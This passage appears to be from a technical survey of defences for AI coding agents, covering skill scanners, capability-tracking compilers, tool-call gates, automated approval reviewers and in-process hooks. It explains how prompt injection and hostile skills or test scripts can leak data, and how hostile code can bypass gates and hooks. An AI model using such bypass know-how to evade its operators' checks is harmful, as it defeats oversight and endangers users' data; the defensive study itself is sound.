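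How often a scanner's refusals are correct also depends on the share of skills that are hostile. Guo and colleagues cite a count by the security company Snyk, which found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or 1.9%. At that rate, about one in seven of the invented scanner's refusals would be correct. If only 200 of 100,000 skills were hostile, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2% for half its refusals to be correct.

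A scanner's alert is therefore better treated as a reason to look more closely than as a verdict. A marketplace would struggle to review ten thousand flagged skills by hand, but a company that considers 50 skills a year would expect about five false alarms from the invented scanner, few enough for someone to read each flagged skill. Even careful review may find nothing. In *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious agent tools, two researchers inspected 200 randomly chosen real-world tools that a scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any.

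### Limiting what code is able to do

No scanner can correctly predict what every program will do, because the general question is undecidable. An operator can instead accept only code written in a restricted language, where a program can't perform a dangerous action without permission. A simple version is to ban networking libraries.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough version called TACIT. The agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. Code can use a resource only if it holds a capability for that resource, which is an ordinary program value such as a file handle.

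The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code might use and records them in its type. In an example from *LACUNA* (2026), which uses the same Scala feature, the type of a function that writes to a file *f* must mention *f*. A function whose type mentions no capabilities is called pure, and it can't write to a file or send anything over the network.

TACIT protects secrets by wrapping the contents of protected files and letting the agent's program process them only with pure functions. If the customer records were protected, the program could count or sort them, and the result would stay wrapped. A function that sent a record to an outside server would need a network capability, which pure functions can't use, so the compiler would reject the program before it ran.

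This works only if programs can't discard the tracking. TACIT therefore bans unchecked type conversions and reflection, which lets a running program find and use other code by name. Any code the agent writes later in the session has to pass the same compiler.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using injected instructions and direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets safe in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. The number of trials is modest, but the compiler's rules provide the protection regardless of how well a model resists manipulation. The compiler, library and runtime must all work correctly for the protection to hold, so they are all part of the trusted computing base.

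Agents performed about as well with TACIT as without it. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. Checking a typical program took less than a second. Someone has to write the library and describe each tool in Scala, but the reusable part is only about 1,000 lines.

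TACIT checks programs both before and while they run. The compiler ensures that programs reach files only through TACIT's library, which checks at runtime that each path is inside the permitted folder. The compiler's protection ends when the agent's program starts another program. Safety then depends on the list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox for security-critical uses.

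Analysis can also help decide which permissions to grant. According to *guardscope*, Xiong and colleagues' Skill-Guard system derives its capability limits from reachability analysis, which works out everything that can be reached from a given starting point through a chain of possible steps. If this analysis shows that a code-formatting skill has no legitimate route to the network, for instance, an operator can withhold network access.

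A separate system with almost the same name, *SkillGuard* (2026), has each skill declare the capabilities it may need and maps the agent's tool calls to those capabilities at runtime. A declaration restricts nothing unless it is enforced. For example, skills can already list "allowed tools", but according to documentation cited in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), the list only lets those tools run without a permission prompt and doesn't block others.

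*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) sets a higher standard by requiring a machine-checkable proof that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. Someone would still have to decide whether those capabilities are reasonable.

### Code that arrives after the check

Each method depends on an assumption about code that a program loads or generates later. A pattern scanner or a model-based reviewer checks only the text it is given, so its verdict holds only if nothing important is added afterwards. Data-flow analysis requires knowing what the program can call. If the program will load unknown code, a careful analyser has to reject the program or assume that code could do anything. Pinning helps only if the pins cover later downloads, and tracked capabilities work only if the new code goes through the same compiler.

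These assumptions often fail for skills. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that a skill's instructions may only tell the agent to run a script, which contains the harmful commands and might come from the network. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a scanner that missed one vulnerability in its reference set, in a skill that fetched content during installation. That content became standing instructions for later sessions. The paper recommends restricting what the agent can access while it runs, in addition to scanning.

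Unchanged code can become dangerous when the operator installs something else beside it. One skill might read customer records for a report while another posts messages to an outside service. Each might pass a scan on its own, but together they could leak the records. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, study how individually safe skills can form unsafe sets. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that summarises what each skill can receive, produce and affect, and uses the summaries to search for dangerous combinations. An operator who adds a skill should therefore check it together with those already installed.

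### What this means for the test script

In the running example, the developer already trusts the repository, so its origin alone gives little reason to refuse the script. A pin is more useful because it would show that the script had changed since someone last reviewed it. But the agent may edit the tests while fixing the bug, so the check would have to be repeated before every test run.

A scan could find the hostile code if the script openly reads a file outside the project and connects to an unknown server. But legitimate test suites also read files and open connections, so a strict scanner would often stop the agent from testing its work. TACIT wouldn't solve this problem, because it would check only the short program in which the agent asks to run the tests. The test runner is an external command, so the compiler's rules don't apply to the script.

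The scan can protect the customer records only by leading the operator to refuse the script. If the script passes, protecting them requires a control that is still active while it runs.

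## Checking each tool call before it is carried out

A gate runs later than a scanner, after the agent has chosen an action but before the harness carries it out. It can therefore use the exact command, the files or recipients the command names, and a record of what the agent has done so far.

### What happens while the harness waits

Some harnesses let an operator attach a gate through a hook, a point at which the harness stops and runs a program that the operator supplies. Google's *হুক* ("Hooks"), a page of developer documentation in Bengali, describes hooks for an agent that works in a remote sandbox. The steps are:

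1. The model proposes a tool call, and the harness pauses the agent.
2. The harness sends the gate the tool's name and arguments. For a shell command, these include the full text of the command.
3. The gate compares the call with its policy.
4. The gate returns "allow" or "deny". After a denial, the harness skips the call and gives the model the reason, so the model can try something else.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that can allow a tool call, block it or hold it as "pending" until a person reviews it. The gate first extracts all the text from the call's arguments, because a harmful string can sit deep inside nested lists and records. It searches up to 32 levels down and treats the call as suspicious if it has to stop before reaching all the text. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack, such as database commands hidden in a search term,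 and applies the operator's own rules. It blocks calls that break a rule, holds high-risk calls and allows the rest.

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks assembled from known techniques, and it stopped all of them. It also stopped 6 of 500 legitimate calls, all of them database queries that resembled an attack. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a model typically takes at least a second to respond, so speed is rarely a reason to leave out a gate like this. Coverage is a bigger problem, because Aegis intercepts calls in the software library through which the agent contacts the model and misses any call that a program makes by another route.

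An operator also has to decide what happens when the gate fails. In Google's system, the harness carries out the call if the gate crashes, takes too long or returns an answer the harness can't read. This is called failing open. It keeps a broken script from halting the agent, but the security rule isn't enforced whenever the gate has a fault. Failing closed, which means refusing the call, is safer for a gate that protects customer records.

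The gate's security also depends on where it runs. Google's command hooks run inside the agent's sandbox, and the harness reads their settings from a file there that may come with the repository. Unless something else protects those files, hostile code that runs once could weaken the gate for later calls. A hook can also send each call to an outside server, which puts the policy out of the code's reach, but the settings that name the server stay in the sandbox.

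### One rule and its evaluation

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing a gate's rules. This one is for an agent that can move money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, and the model proposes a call to the Transfer tool. The tool's name matches the trigger, so the gate evaluates the check. `is_to_family_member` is a short function that the operator supplies, and the exclamation mark means "not". If Bob is the user's son, the function returns true, so the check is false and the transfer goes ahead. If Bob is a colleague, the check is true, and the harness prompts the user to confirm the transfer.

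The rule depends on that function having an accurate list of family members. It also covers only the Transfer tool, and AgentSpec allows any action that no rule matches. If the agent can move money another way, the operator must write another rule.

By contrast, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any tool call that no rule matches. Its rules allow or forbid a named tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions, and it checks the "forbid" rules for that tool before the "allow" rules. A tool that the operator forgot is therefore blocked rather than left unguarded, but somebody has to list everything the agent may do.

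Progent has a language model write a policy from the user's request before the agent has read any outside content. As the agent works, the model may propose changes to the policy. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If it would, the change needs approval, so a manipulated model can't give the agent more power on its own. Other changes take effect automatically.

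Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions to misdirect an agent. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, even with every request for broader permissions approved. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each such request, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed policy changes needed approval, so this review need not take much time. The initial policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules set before the agent read anything an attacker could have written.

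An operator can build Progent into the agent or run it as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers. The proxy requires no change to the agent's code, but it can't check tools built into the agent. If the shell is built in, the proxy wouldn't check the command that runs the hostile test script.

### Comparing text, actions and history

The simplest gates check a tool call for specific text. Google's sample hook, for example, blocks any command that contains a particular deletion command. Such a rule would also block a harmless command that only prints that text, and it would miss a deletion written another way.

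Text rules work better when the call contains the whole program. If an agent writes a short Python program and asks to run it, the program is the tool's argument, so the gate can check all of it. One AgentSpec rule matches programs that fetch a page from an unapproved website and also print or save something. Wang and colleagues report that their rules intercepted over 90% of the unsafe programs in their tests. But they wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks under test, and they acknowledge that data-flow analysis would be more accurate.

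A typed action describes a call by its parts, such as the operation, the object it affects and the other arguments. For a messaging tool, a Progent rule can allow messages only to Alice, whatever their content. A shell tool is harder to check because its argument is a single string that has to be translated into typed actions.

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that checks a translation of each Linux command. A separate component converts the command into an operation, its arguments and the files they refer to. If the command gives a program by its path, the component also records a hash of the program. The gate then judges each file by its actual location, so a link inside the project folder that leads to the customer file counts as the customer file. When the component can't work out what a command would do, it reports that instead of guessing.

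History-aware rules also use earlier events. An AgentSpec function can examine everything the agent has done in the session. CaMeL goes further by labeling each piece of data with its origin and checking those labels at each tool call, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL also works out the agent's steps from the user's trusted request, so untrusted content cannot change them. A gate that only checks whether the agent may send email can't stop it from emailing secrets to an attacker, but a gate that tracks origins could refuse to send to an address that came from an untrusted web page.

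Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL, which provides this extra information, requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and affects how well the agent does its tasks. CaMeL runs its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features inherited from Python still prevent strong guarantees about information flow. CaMeL's labels would also be of little help once a tool starts an outside program, such as a test runner, because CaMeL's interpreter no longer handles the data. ActPlane can follow the data further because the kernel attaches its labels to processes and files.

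### From human approval to automated approval

Some calls need judgement that fixed rules can't supply, so gates often send them to a person for approval. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts.

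Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. How often people stop dangerous commands is a more useful measure. The blog Hyrax reports a test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). People stopped roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The figures come from Anthropic's study of its own product, so they need independent confirmation.

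Anthropic has since moved most of these decisions from people to software. In March it introduced auto mode, in which Claude makes the permission decisions and further safeguards monitor actions before they run (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). All users could choose it by July, and in August it became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that approves or denies requests in place of the user. It reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

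According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent keeps the same sandbox limits on files and the network, and only the reviewer is different. This division of work is sensible because the reviewing agent receives the planned action and recent context, so it can judge whether the action fits the user's request, which a fixed rule usually can't. That context may include text from an attacker, who could try to steer the reviewer too. The sandbox still confines everything the reviewer hasn't approved.

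Models also disagree about what to approve. Jing sent three models 99 requests that the Linux gate denies. For 4.0% to 52.5% of the requests, depending on the model, the most common answer was to carry out the action immediately. This test was only exploratory, because the requests went through a third-party service and nothing confirmed which models had answered.

### A detailed test of one gate

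Jing's October 2026 preprint is unusual because it examines how often a gate decides correctly and the limits of the information available to it. Jing fixed the correct answers to 61 test cases in advance. The gate decided all 61 correctly in both rounds, one with a declaration of which files the action was meant to affect and one without.

A perfect score may only mean that the tests are easy. Jing therefore made 50 versions of the gate, each with a deliberate fault, and checked whether a larger set of tests would detect the faults. The tests detected 46. Three of the missed faults involved situations that no test covered, and detecting the fourth depended on which files were on the test machine. The 46 out of 50 measures how sensitive the tests are, not the share of attacks the gate would stop.

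In the next experiment, Jing ran real scripts, 57 harmful and 8 benign, with and without the gate, and compared the files on the machine before and after. The gate reduced the number of scripts that had harmful effects from 25 of 65 to none, and all eight benign scripts still ran.

Eight benign scripts are too few to show that false denials are rare. A gate that wrongly refused one benign script in five would still have about one chance in six of passing all eight. The gate also returned "ask" for all eight, because of comments and other standard text around their commands. They passed because Jing's harness stopped only scripts that the gate denied. When the harness stopped "ask" scripts too, it blocked all eight, although removing the standard text first solved the problem.

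A separate audit had less favorable results. Jing adapted 216 commands from an earlier Windows study and predicted that the gate would refuse all those it was expected to refuse, but it allowed 30 of them. Nine of the 30 came from mistakes in adapting the commands, and ten from differences in how the two systems protect files. In the other eleven, the attack was in a script or document, and the gate had received only a command that referred to that file.

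The study states three main limits:

- **State.** The gate judges each statement in a sequence separately. If one statement changes a setting that affects the next, the gate doesn't take the change into account.
- **Unresolved names.** If a command uses a symbolic name without a path, the gate can't work out what the name refers to.
- **Effects outside the filesystem.** The gate reasons about files and programs. A network request may affect no file at all, so the gate can't judge the upload of customer records in the running example.

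The study also has a single author, Jing, who wrote the rules, the test cases and the deliberate faults. Jing acknowledges that all three may share a blind spot. The results show that a gate can accurately apply a clear policy about files, but they can't establish a failure rate for commands in general.

### How refusals can help an agent succeed

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that refusals can help an agent complete its work, although people usually see them as a drawback of security. Their study used a benchmark in which an agent serves airline customers under a written policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. Of the failures by the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% left the database wrong without any error message.

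The team added four gates, each a short deterministic function that reads the proposed call and the current database. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials. A repeat with 750 new trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A gate kept the database correct by refusing a forbidden change, and its explanation gave the agent a chance to find a permitted solution.

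In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, compared with at most 1 of 16 without them. The gate checks the booking itself, so the customer's false claims don't affect the result.

Nearly all of the overall gain came from the gate that checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, and all 161 of its refusals were correct. Only 2 of the 42 refusals by a gate for baggage rules were correct, which shows that a deterministic gate can be consistently wrong.

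The gates produced no gain in a similar retail test, where the tools already refuse most forbidden requests. An operator who controls a tool should therefore consider putting the rule in the tool itself, where it also applies to calls that bypass the gate. The positive result comes from one kind of task, and the team had no separate tasks for testing the finished gates. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

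### Approving exact bytes, once

A user who approves a command that runs a test script has not reviewed later changes to that script, and broader approvals leave more unreviewed. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The session-wide option reduces prompts, but it also allows later actions that nobody has examined.

Jing uses a much narrower approval, issuing a credential that records the operation, its full arguments, the identities of the files and a hash of the content. If any of these has changed when the request arrives, the system refuses the request. The credential works only once, so an attacker can't reuse an approved request later. Signed capability tokens can apply similar limits at remote services.

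Like a pin, the hash has to cover every file that will run, and those files must not change after the comparison. The harness could prevent such changes by running a copy that the agent can't edit.

Single use also slows verification, because Jing's system reads its whole record of credentials each time it verifies one. This takes about 19 milliseconds when the record holds 10,000 credentials. Jing expects that storing the record more efficiently would remove most of this delay. The work of approving actions is harder to reduce. An agent that edits and tests its work 20 times would need 20 approvals, which would soon produce approval fatigue. Human approval of exact bytes therefore suits rare and serious actions, such as deploying software or deleting a database, better than routine tests.

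### Why approving "run the tests" says so little

Shi and colleagues check each tool call before it is carried out because an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. Even the hostile test script runs only because the agent made a call to run the tests, but that call doesn't describe what the script will do.

| Kind of gate | What it can use | What it can establish about "run the tests" |
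| --- | --- | --- |
| Text rule | The command | It contains no forbidden text |
| Typed action | The program and the files named in the command | The test runner will start on files inside the project |
| History-aware rule | Earlier calls and the origins of data | Whether the agent has edited the tests or installed anything |
| Model-based approval | The task and recent context | Running the tests is a normal part of fixing a bug |

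All of these gates could reasonably allow the call, because the customer file and the outside server appear only in the script.

The gate could also read the script. Jing's harness gives the gate the full text of each script, because the gate could not assess a script's contents from the command alone. This amounts to a pre-run check immediately before execution. It leaves less time for the script to change afterward, but it would still have the weaknesses of any scanner.

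The gate can more reliably control where the script runs. A typed rule could allow the test command only if the harness starts it in a sandbox with no access to the customer file or the outside network. The gate would then only have to check how the harness starts the tests, and the sandbox would restrict what the script can do.

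## Intercepting calls inside a program that may be hostile

A gate approves the command to run the tests before the script requests to open the customer file, so it can't check that request. A check inside the test process would receive the request, including the file's path, when the script makes it. But the hostile code runs in the same process and may be able to interfere with the check.

The objection that runtime checks are useless once hostile code is executing is strongest when the checks run inside the same program as that code. The maintainers of Python, Node.js and Java largely accept this objection for their own built-in checks. Whether it applies to other checks depends on what the attacker controls, when the check acts, and whether anything isolates the checker from the hostile code.

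### Four ways to put a check inside a program

The simplest way to intercept a call is to wrap the function being called. pratikdhanave's *maf governance with agt* shows how to do this with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package of security controls for agents. The developer supplies a tool function and a policy file, and gets back a new function that checks each call against the policy and raises an error if the call is forbidden. The wrapper protects only against callers that use the new function.

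Policy middleware applies the same idea to all of an agent's tools by passing every call through a chain of components before it reaches the tool. In an example from May, Microsoft (2026) uses one component to apply the policy, another to restrict the agent to a list of tools, and a third to write an audit record. The middleware can block a call, but it runs in the same process as the agent's code, so its protection depends on what else is in that process.

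Audit hooks work at a lower level. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, proposed them for Python, and they arrived in version 3.8. If the operator adds a hook to the process that runs the hostile test script, the steps are:

1. The script asks Python to open the customer file.
2. Before opening it, Python raises an event that includes the file's path and whether the script wants to read or write.
3. Python passes the event to each hook in turn.
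4. A hook compares the path with its policy. It can record the event, stop the operation by raising an error, or end the whole process.

Other events cover importing a module, turning text into executable code, and connecting to a network address. If the script sends a request through Python's standard web library, the event can include the outgoing data, so a hook can examine it before encryption hides it from the kernel. Dower proposed hooks partly because monitoring tools outside Python lack this context. Such a tool might report that a program has started listening on a port without showing what in the program led to it.

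A language runtime can also have its own permission model. Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Node.js' *Permissions* describes a flag that makes the runtime refuse access to files, the network and other processes unless the operator grants it. A running program can also give up permissions, but it can't get them back. For example, it might read its settings at startup and then drop its permission to read the settings folder. This affects only later requests, so files that are already open stay open.

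All these checks can be fast because the request doesn't have to leave the process. Dower's benchmarks showed no significant slowdown from adding the events to Python when no hooks were attached. The time a hook takes depends on what it does.

### Why sharing a process weakens the checker

An operating system protects processes from one another, but it normally doesn't separate the parts of a single process. They share memory, and the kernel grants the process as a whole access to files and connections. When the kernel receives a process's request to read a file, it can't determine whether the checker or the hostile code made the request.

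Suppose an operator adds a hook that refuses access to the customer file. The hook, its policy and its unsent records are in the test process's memory. Hostile code can change them if it gains write access to that memory, and it may also find a way to act without raising an event. The hook therefore fails Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked.

Running the checker in the same process as the code it checks also defeats the purpose of keeping the checker small. A 50-line hook is easy to review, but code that can alter the hook can bypass it. The trusted computing base therefore includes everything in the process, even the hostile test script.

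Python has no function for removing or replacing a hook, but this protects the hook only from code that goes through Python's programming interface.

Restricting Python from within is also difficult because the language needs many of the features that an attacker could misuse. Dower gives the example of turning text into executable code. Removing that ability would stop Python from importing ordinary source files, but keeping any of it leaves too many indirect ways to use it. He reports that all of the many attempts to build a sandbox inside CPython, the standard version of Python, have failed.

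### What language maintainers promise

Python's *sys* documentation says that hooks are unsuitable for building a sandbox and that "malicious code can trivially disable or bypass hooks" that a program adds from Python. It says that, at a minimum, the operator must add any hook that matters to security in C before Python starts, and must remove or closely monitor modules that let a program alter memory directly.

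Dower (2022), in *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, added that warning to the documentation after a misunderstanding. A 2021 hacking contest had used audit hooks to build a challenge, and people then reported several problems to Python's security team. On the project's issue tracker, vstinner (2021) pointed out that the original design explicitly excludes sandboxes. christian.heimes (2021) agreed, and described hooks as a way to capture an event and analyse it afterwards.

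Node.js compares its permission model to a "seat belt" that stops trusted code from unintentionally changing files or using resources. The permission model gives no security guarantees against malicious code. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* quotes the project's threat model, which treats all code Node.js runs as trusted, including every package installed from npm, so an attack that requires a malicious third-party package doesn't count as a vulnerability in Node.js.

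Java 1.0 included a Security Manager to contain applets, small programs that a browser downloaded from websites. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) describes how Java's built-in libraries consulted the Security Manager before opening a file or using the network. Java then had only eight packages of these libraries, so its developers could realistically add a check before every dangerous operation.

Java 1.2 extended the Security Manager to all code and gave each part of a program its own permissions. When a program tried to read a file, the Security Manager checked all the running code that had led to the request. If an application had asked a library to read the file, both needed permission. This kept untrusted code from using a trusted library's permissions, but it also forced developers to give an application permissions that only its libraries needed. Many granted all permissions because it was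 easier.

Java's libraries grew to contain hundreds of permission checks, and developers had to consider the Security Manager whenever they added a feature. Some permissions allowed a series of operations that were safe individually but dangerous together. The checks were often so slow that Java left the Security Manager off by default, and few applications used it. OpenJDK deprecated it in Java 17 and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (Mullan and Buckley, 2024, *JEP 486*).

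Java's experience mainly shows how hard it is to achieve complete mediation in a large and growing library. It doesn't show that in-process checks are useless. OpenJDK's case for retiring the Security Manager rests mainly on the difficulty of writing permissions, the effort of maintaining the checks, low use, and the many threats that the Security Manager couldn't address. OpenJDK doesn't base its case on hostile code overwriting the Security Manager. Java's memory safety is meant to stop a program from writing wherever it likes, so the designers had some basis for putting hostile code and its checker in one process.

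OpenJDK now recommends isolating the whole Java runtime from sensitive resources, for example with containers or virtual machines. Some developers still want finer control. In a message quoted in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24* (Buckley, 2024), Loïc Mathieu asks for a way to stop a plugin from starting new processes or opening files outside its working folder. A container around the whole application would impose the same limits on the plugin and the code that loads it.

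### What Microsoft promises for its toolkit

When Microsoft (2026) launched the Agent Governance Toolkit in April, it compared agents to untrusted programs sharing a computer, a problem that operating systems had solved with kernels, privilege rings and process isolation. The toolkit borrows some of these terms, but its *Architecture* page calls the comparison a metaphor and states that "the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter". *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* likewise describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation.

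Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists trust boundaries that separate agents from people, other agents, tools, and the systems that build and deploy software. It lists none between the policy engine and the agent's own code. If a developer imports a malicious package into the agent's process, that package shares the interpreter with the policy engine.

The agent would normally run the hostile test script in a separate process with its own memory, so the script couldn't directly overwrite the toolkit's policy engine. But the engine, like any gate, would receive only the command that starts the tests.

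For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container, with the middleware inside. The container can keep hostile code in the agent's process away from a customer file elsewhere on the machine, but it doesn't protect the middleware, because both are inside the container. The middleware applies detailed rules to tool calls, and the container limits the damage if hostile code gets past the middleware.

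Microsoft also claims that the toolkit was the first to address all ten risks that OWASP, a software security organisation, lists for AI agents. The vendor's claim isn't evidence that the toolkit can withstand hostile code in its own process. Microsoft measures policy enforcement with its own suite of 30 scenarios and cautions that the results are specific to that suite.

Protecting the engine does not help if the operator loads no policy, because the toolkit then allows every action, even though a dashboard may still describe the agent as "governed". For production, Microsoft recommends strict mode, which denies any action that no rule permits. The toolkit also denies the action if an error occurs while the engine evaluates a policy.

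### When the code is honest and only the model is misled

Defenders of in-process checks can reply that an attacker who only steers the model never puts hostile code in the process. The harness and tools contain no code written to attack the checker, so sharing memory with them does no harm.

This reply assumes that the attacker can influence only the model's requests. The airline agent that Reddy and colleagues tested nearly met that condition because it had only a fixed set of tools. Moving its gates to a separate process would have done little to improve their decisions when customers lied.

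The tools must also treat the model's text only as data. If a flaw in a tool lets an attacker turn an argument into running code, the attacker is no longer limited to making requests. An operator who relies on this reply must therefore review the tools as well as the policy, and know where every package in the process came from.

A coding agent usually fails the test because it can write and run programs. A single approved command can therefore let a steered model run hostile code. The reply still holds for the agent's other tools, such as one that sends messages, but only until hostile code can interfere with the harness.

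Even if no one tampers with the checker, its policy may allow harmful actions. Microsoft acknowledges that an agent allowed to read a database and send chat messages could post the customer list in a public channel.

### When the check acts first

A checker can be in place before any hostile code runs, most clearly when it refuses to load the code at all. Python has a second kind of hook for this, which handles files that Python is about to execute. The kernel treats a Python script as ordinary data, so it can't easily apply the rules it uses for executable programs, but Python can distinguish a file it opens to execute from one it opens to read.

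An operator can supply a handler that reads the script, compares its hash with a list of approved files, and gives Python the bytes it checked. Since Python runs that copy from memory, nobody can change the script between the check and its use. If the hash isn't on the list, the handler refuses the file, so the hostile code never starts and the objection to checking it from inside its own process doesn't apply.

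This protection assumes that no code already running in the process is hostile. If one hostile module gets onto the approved list, it may interfere with the checks on later modules. As with any pin, each legitimate edit to a test also needs a new approval. The handler covers only code that Python loads from files, so Dower recommends adding audit hooks to cover code that a program creates in memory.

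Once hostile code is running, a hook may still stop its first forbidden action. For example, the test script might immediately try to open the customer file, and the hook would block the attempt. Dower points out that a program ordinarily can't detect hooks, so an attacker may not know a particular machine has them. He accepts that this is security by obscurity but defends it as a useful first step where other protections exist.

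A defender who relies on a hook inside a hostile program has to assume that the program will make its forbidden request before it interferes with the hook. That may be true of a crude attack, but an attacker can prepare every copy of the code to deal with hooks, with little extra work and without knowing which machines use them. A test with ordinary malware can therefore show only that hooks stop attackers who haven't prepared for them.

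Hooks are better suited to recording what happened. Dower argues that during an intrusion, detection matters more than early prevention, because blocking an attacker tends to push them towards methods that are harder to detect. *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python* (Dower and Heimes, 2019) therefore presents hooks as one part of a complete security solution.

A record is useful only if hostile code can't rewrite it. Suppose a hook sends each event to another machine as it happens. The test script opens the customer file, the hook reports it, and the hostile code then disables the hook. If the other machine is secure, an investigator can rely on the report that the file was opened, but can't conclude from the lack of later reports that no data left the machine running the script.

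Microsoft's toolkit links its audit entries with cryptographic hashes, which can reveal later changes. Microsoft also recommends sending the log to an external store that accepts only new entries. The log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. After a leak, the log may help a company find out what was taken and revoke any exposed passwords.

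### When hostile code can't reach the checker

The strongest reply is that two pieces of code can share a process without having equal access to its memory. Inlined monitors, software fault isolation and WebAssembly all make this possible.

An inlined monitor is a set of checks added to a program by rewriting its code, for instance before every instruction that opens a file. The checks work only if the rest of the program can't skip them or change the data they use. A memory-safe language can guarantee this if it has no features that let code escape its rules, as with TACIT's restricted form of Scala.

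Programs in machine code need another form of protection. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe et al., 1993) describes a method that gives untrusted code its own region of memory and adds instructions that keep the code's writes and jumps inside that region.

Suppose, in a simplified example with decimal addresses, that the untrusted code's region runs from 5000 to 5999 and the checker's data is at 7204. Before every write, an added instruction keeps the last three digits of the address and sets the first digit to 5. If the hostile code tries to write to 7204, the write lands at 5204, so the code may damage its own data but not the checker's. Real systems do this with binary digits.

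A separate verifier can inspect the modified code before it runs and reject it if any of these protections is missing. This is easier than scanning for malware because the verifier only has to confirm that every write and jump follows a fixed form, which an algorithm can decide, rather than predict whether the program will try to steal data. Limiting writes protects the checker from changes, but protecting secrets also requires limiting reads, which takes more time.

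WebAssembly is a code format that browsers and other programs can run with similar isolation. Each WebAssembly program, called a module, normally has its own block of memory, and the runtime confines the module's reads and writes to it. The module can't make system calls and can affect the outside world only through functions supplied by its host, the program that loads it. A module that receives no such functions can calculate but can't open a file or connect to a server.

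If a module does need files, the host can supply a function that checks each path before opening it. This check can be tamper-proof because it runs outside the module's memory, and always invoked because the module has no other route to the file. It is also at a privilege boundary, because the host has rights that the module lacks. The module and the host still share one operating system process, so the objection to in-process checks is too broad if it covers every check made inside the same process.

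This isolation depends on several conditions:

- **The checker has to be outside the isolated code.** If someone puts Python, an audit hook and the hostile test script into the same WebAssembly module, the hook shares its memory with the script again. The host can still limit what the module does to the machine, but the hook is no safer than before.
- **The verifier or runtime has to work correctly.** Either one becomes part of the trusted computing base. A verifier for fault isolation can be fairly small, but a modern WebAssembly runtime often includes a complex compiler.
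- **The host has to limit the functions it supplies.** A function that opens any file would expose the customer records however well the runtime protected its own memory. Hermetic, a tool that blocks calls inside Python, recommends giving an agent a fetched document instead of the ability to fetch one. The same principle applies to a module.
- **The runtime has to be meant for hostile code.** The Node.js threat model counts WebAssembly among the code it trusts, so using the format doesn't by itself provide a security guarantee.

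Memory limits also don't rule out every leak. OpenJDK notes that the Security Manager couldn't prevent attacks based on speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before it knows whether the work is needed and leaves traces that can reveal data. This risk applies to any design that keeps secrets in the same process as hostile code, so it is safer to keep the customer records out of that process.

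The main difficulty in using WebAssembly for the running example is that test suites often start other programs, load compiled libraries and open local network connections. Python can run in WebAssembly, but compiled libraries must also be built for it, and a module can't start an ordinary program unless the host provides a way. WebAssembly is better suited to a small tool or plugin written with these limits in mind. For an arbitrary repository, it is usually easier to run the tests in a separate process and have the kernel restrict what it can do.

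### Which threats each mechanism can handle

The table applies when the operator installed each check before any untrusted code ran and the check's rules forbid the harmful action. "Prepared" hostile code includes measures against the check. The last column covers software fault isolation and WebAssembly with the checker outside the isolated code.

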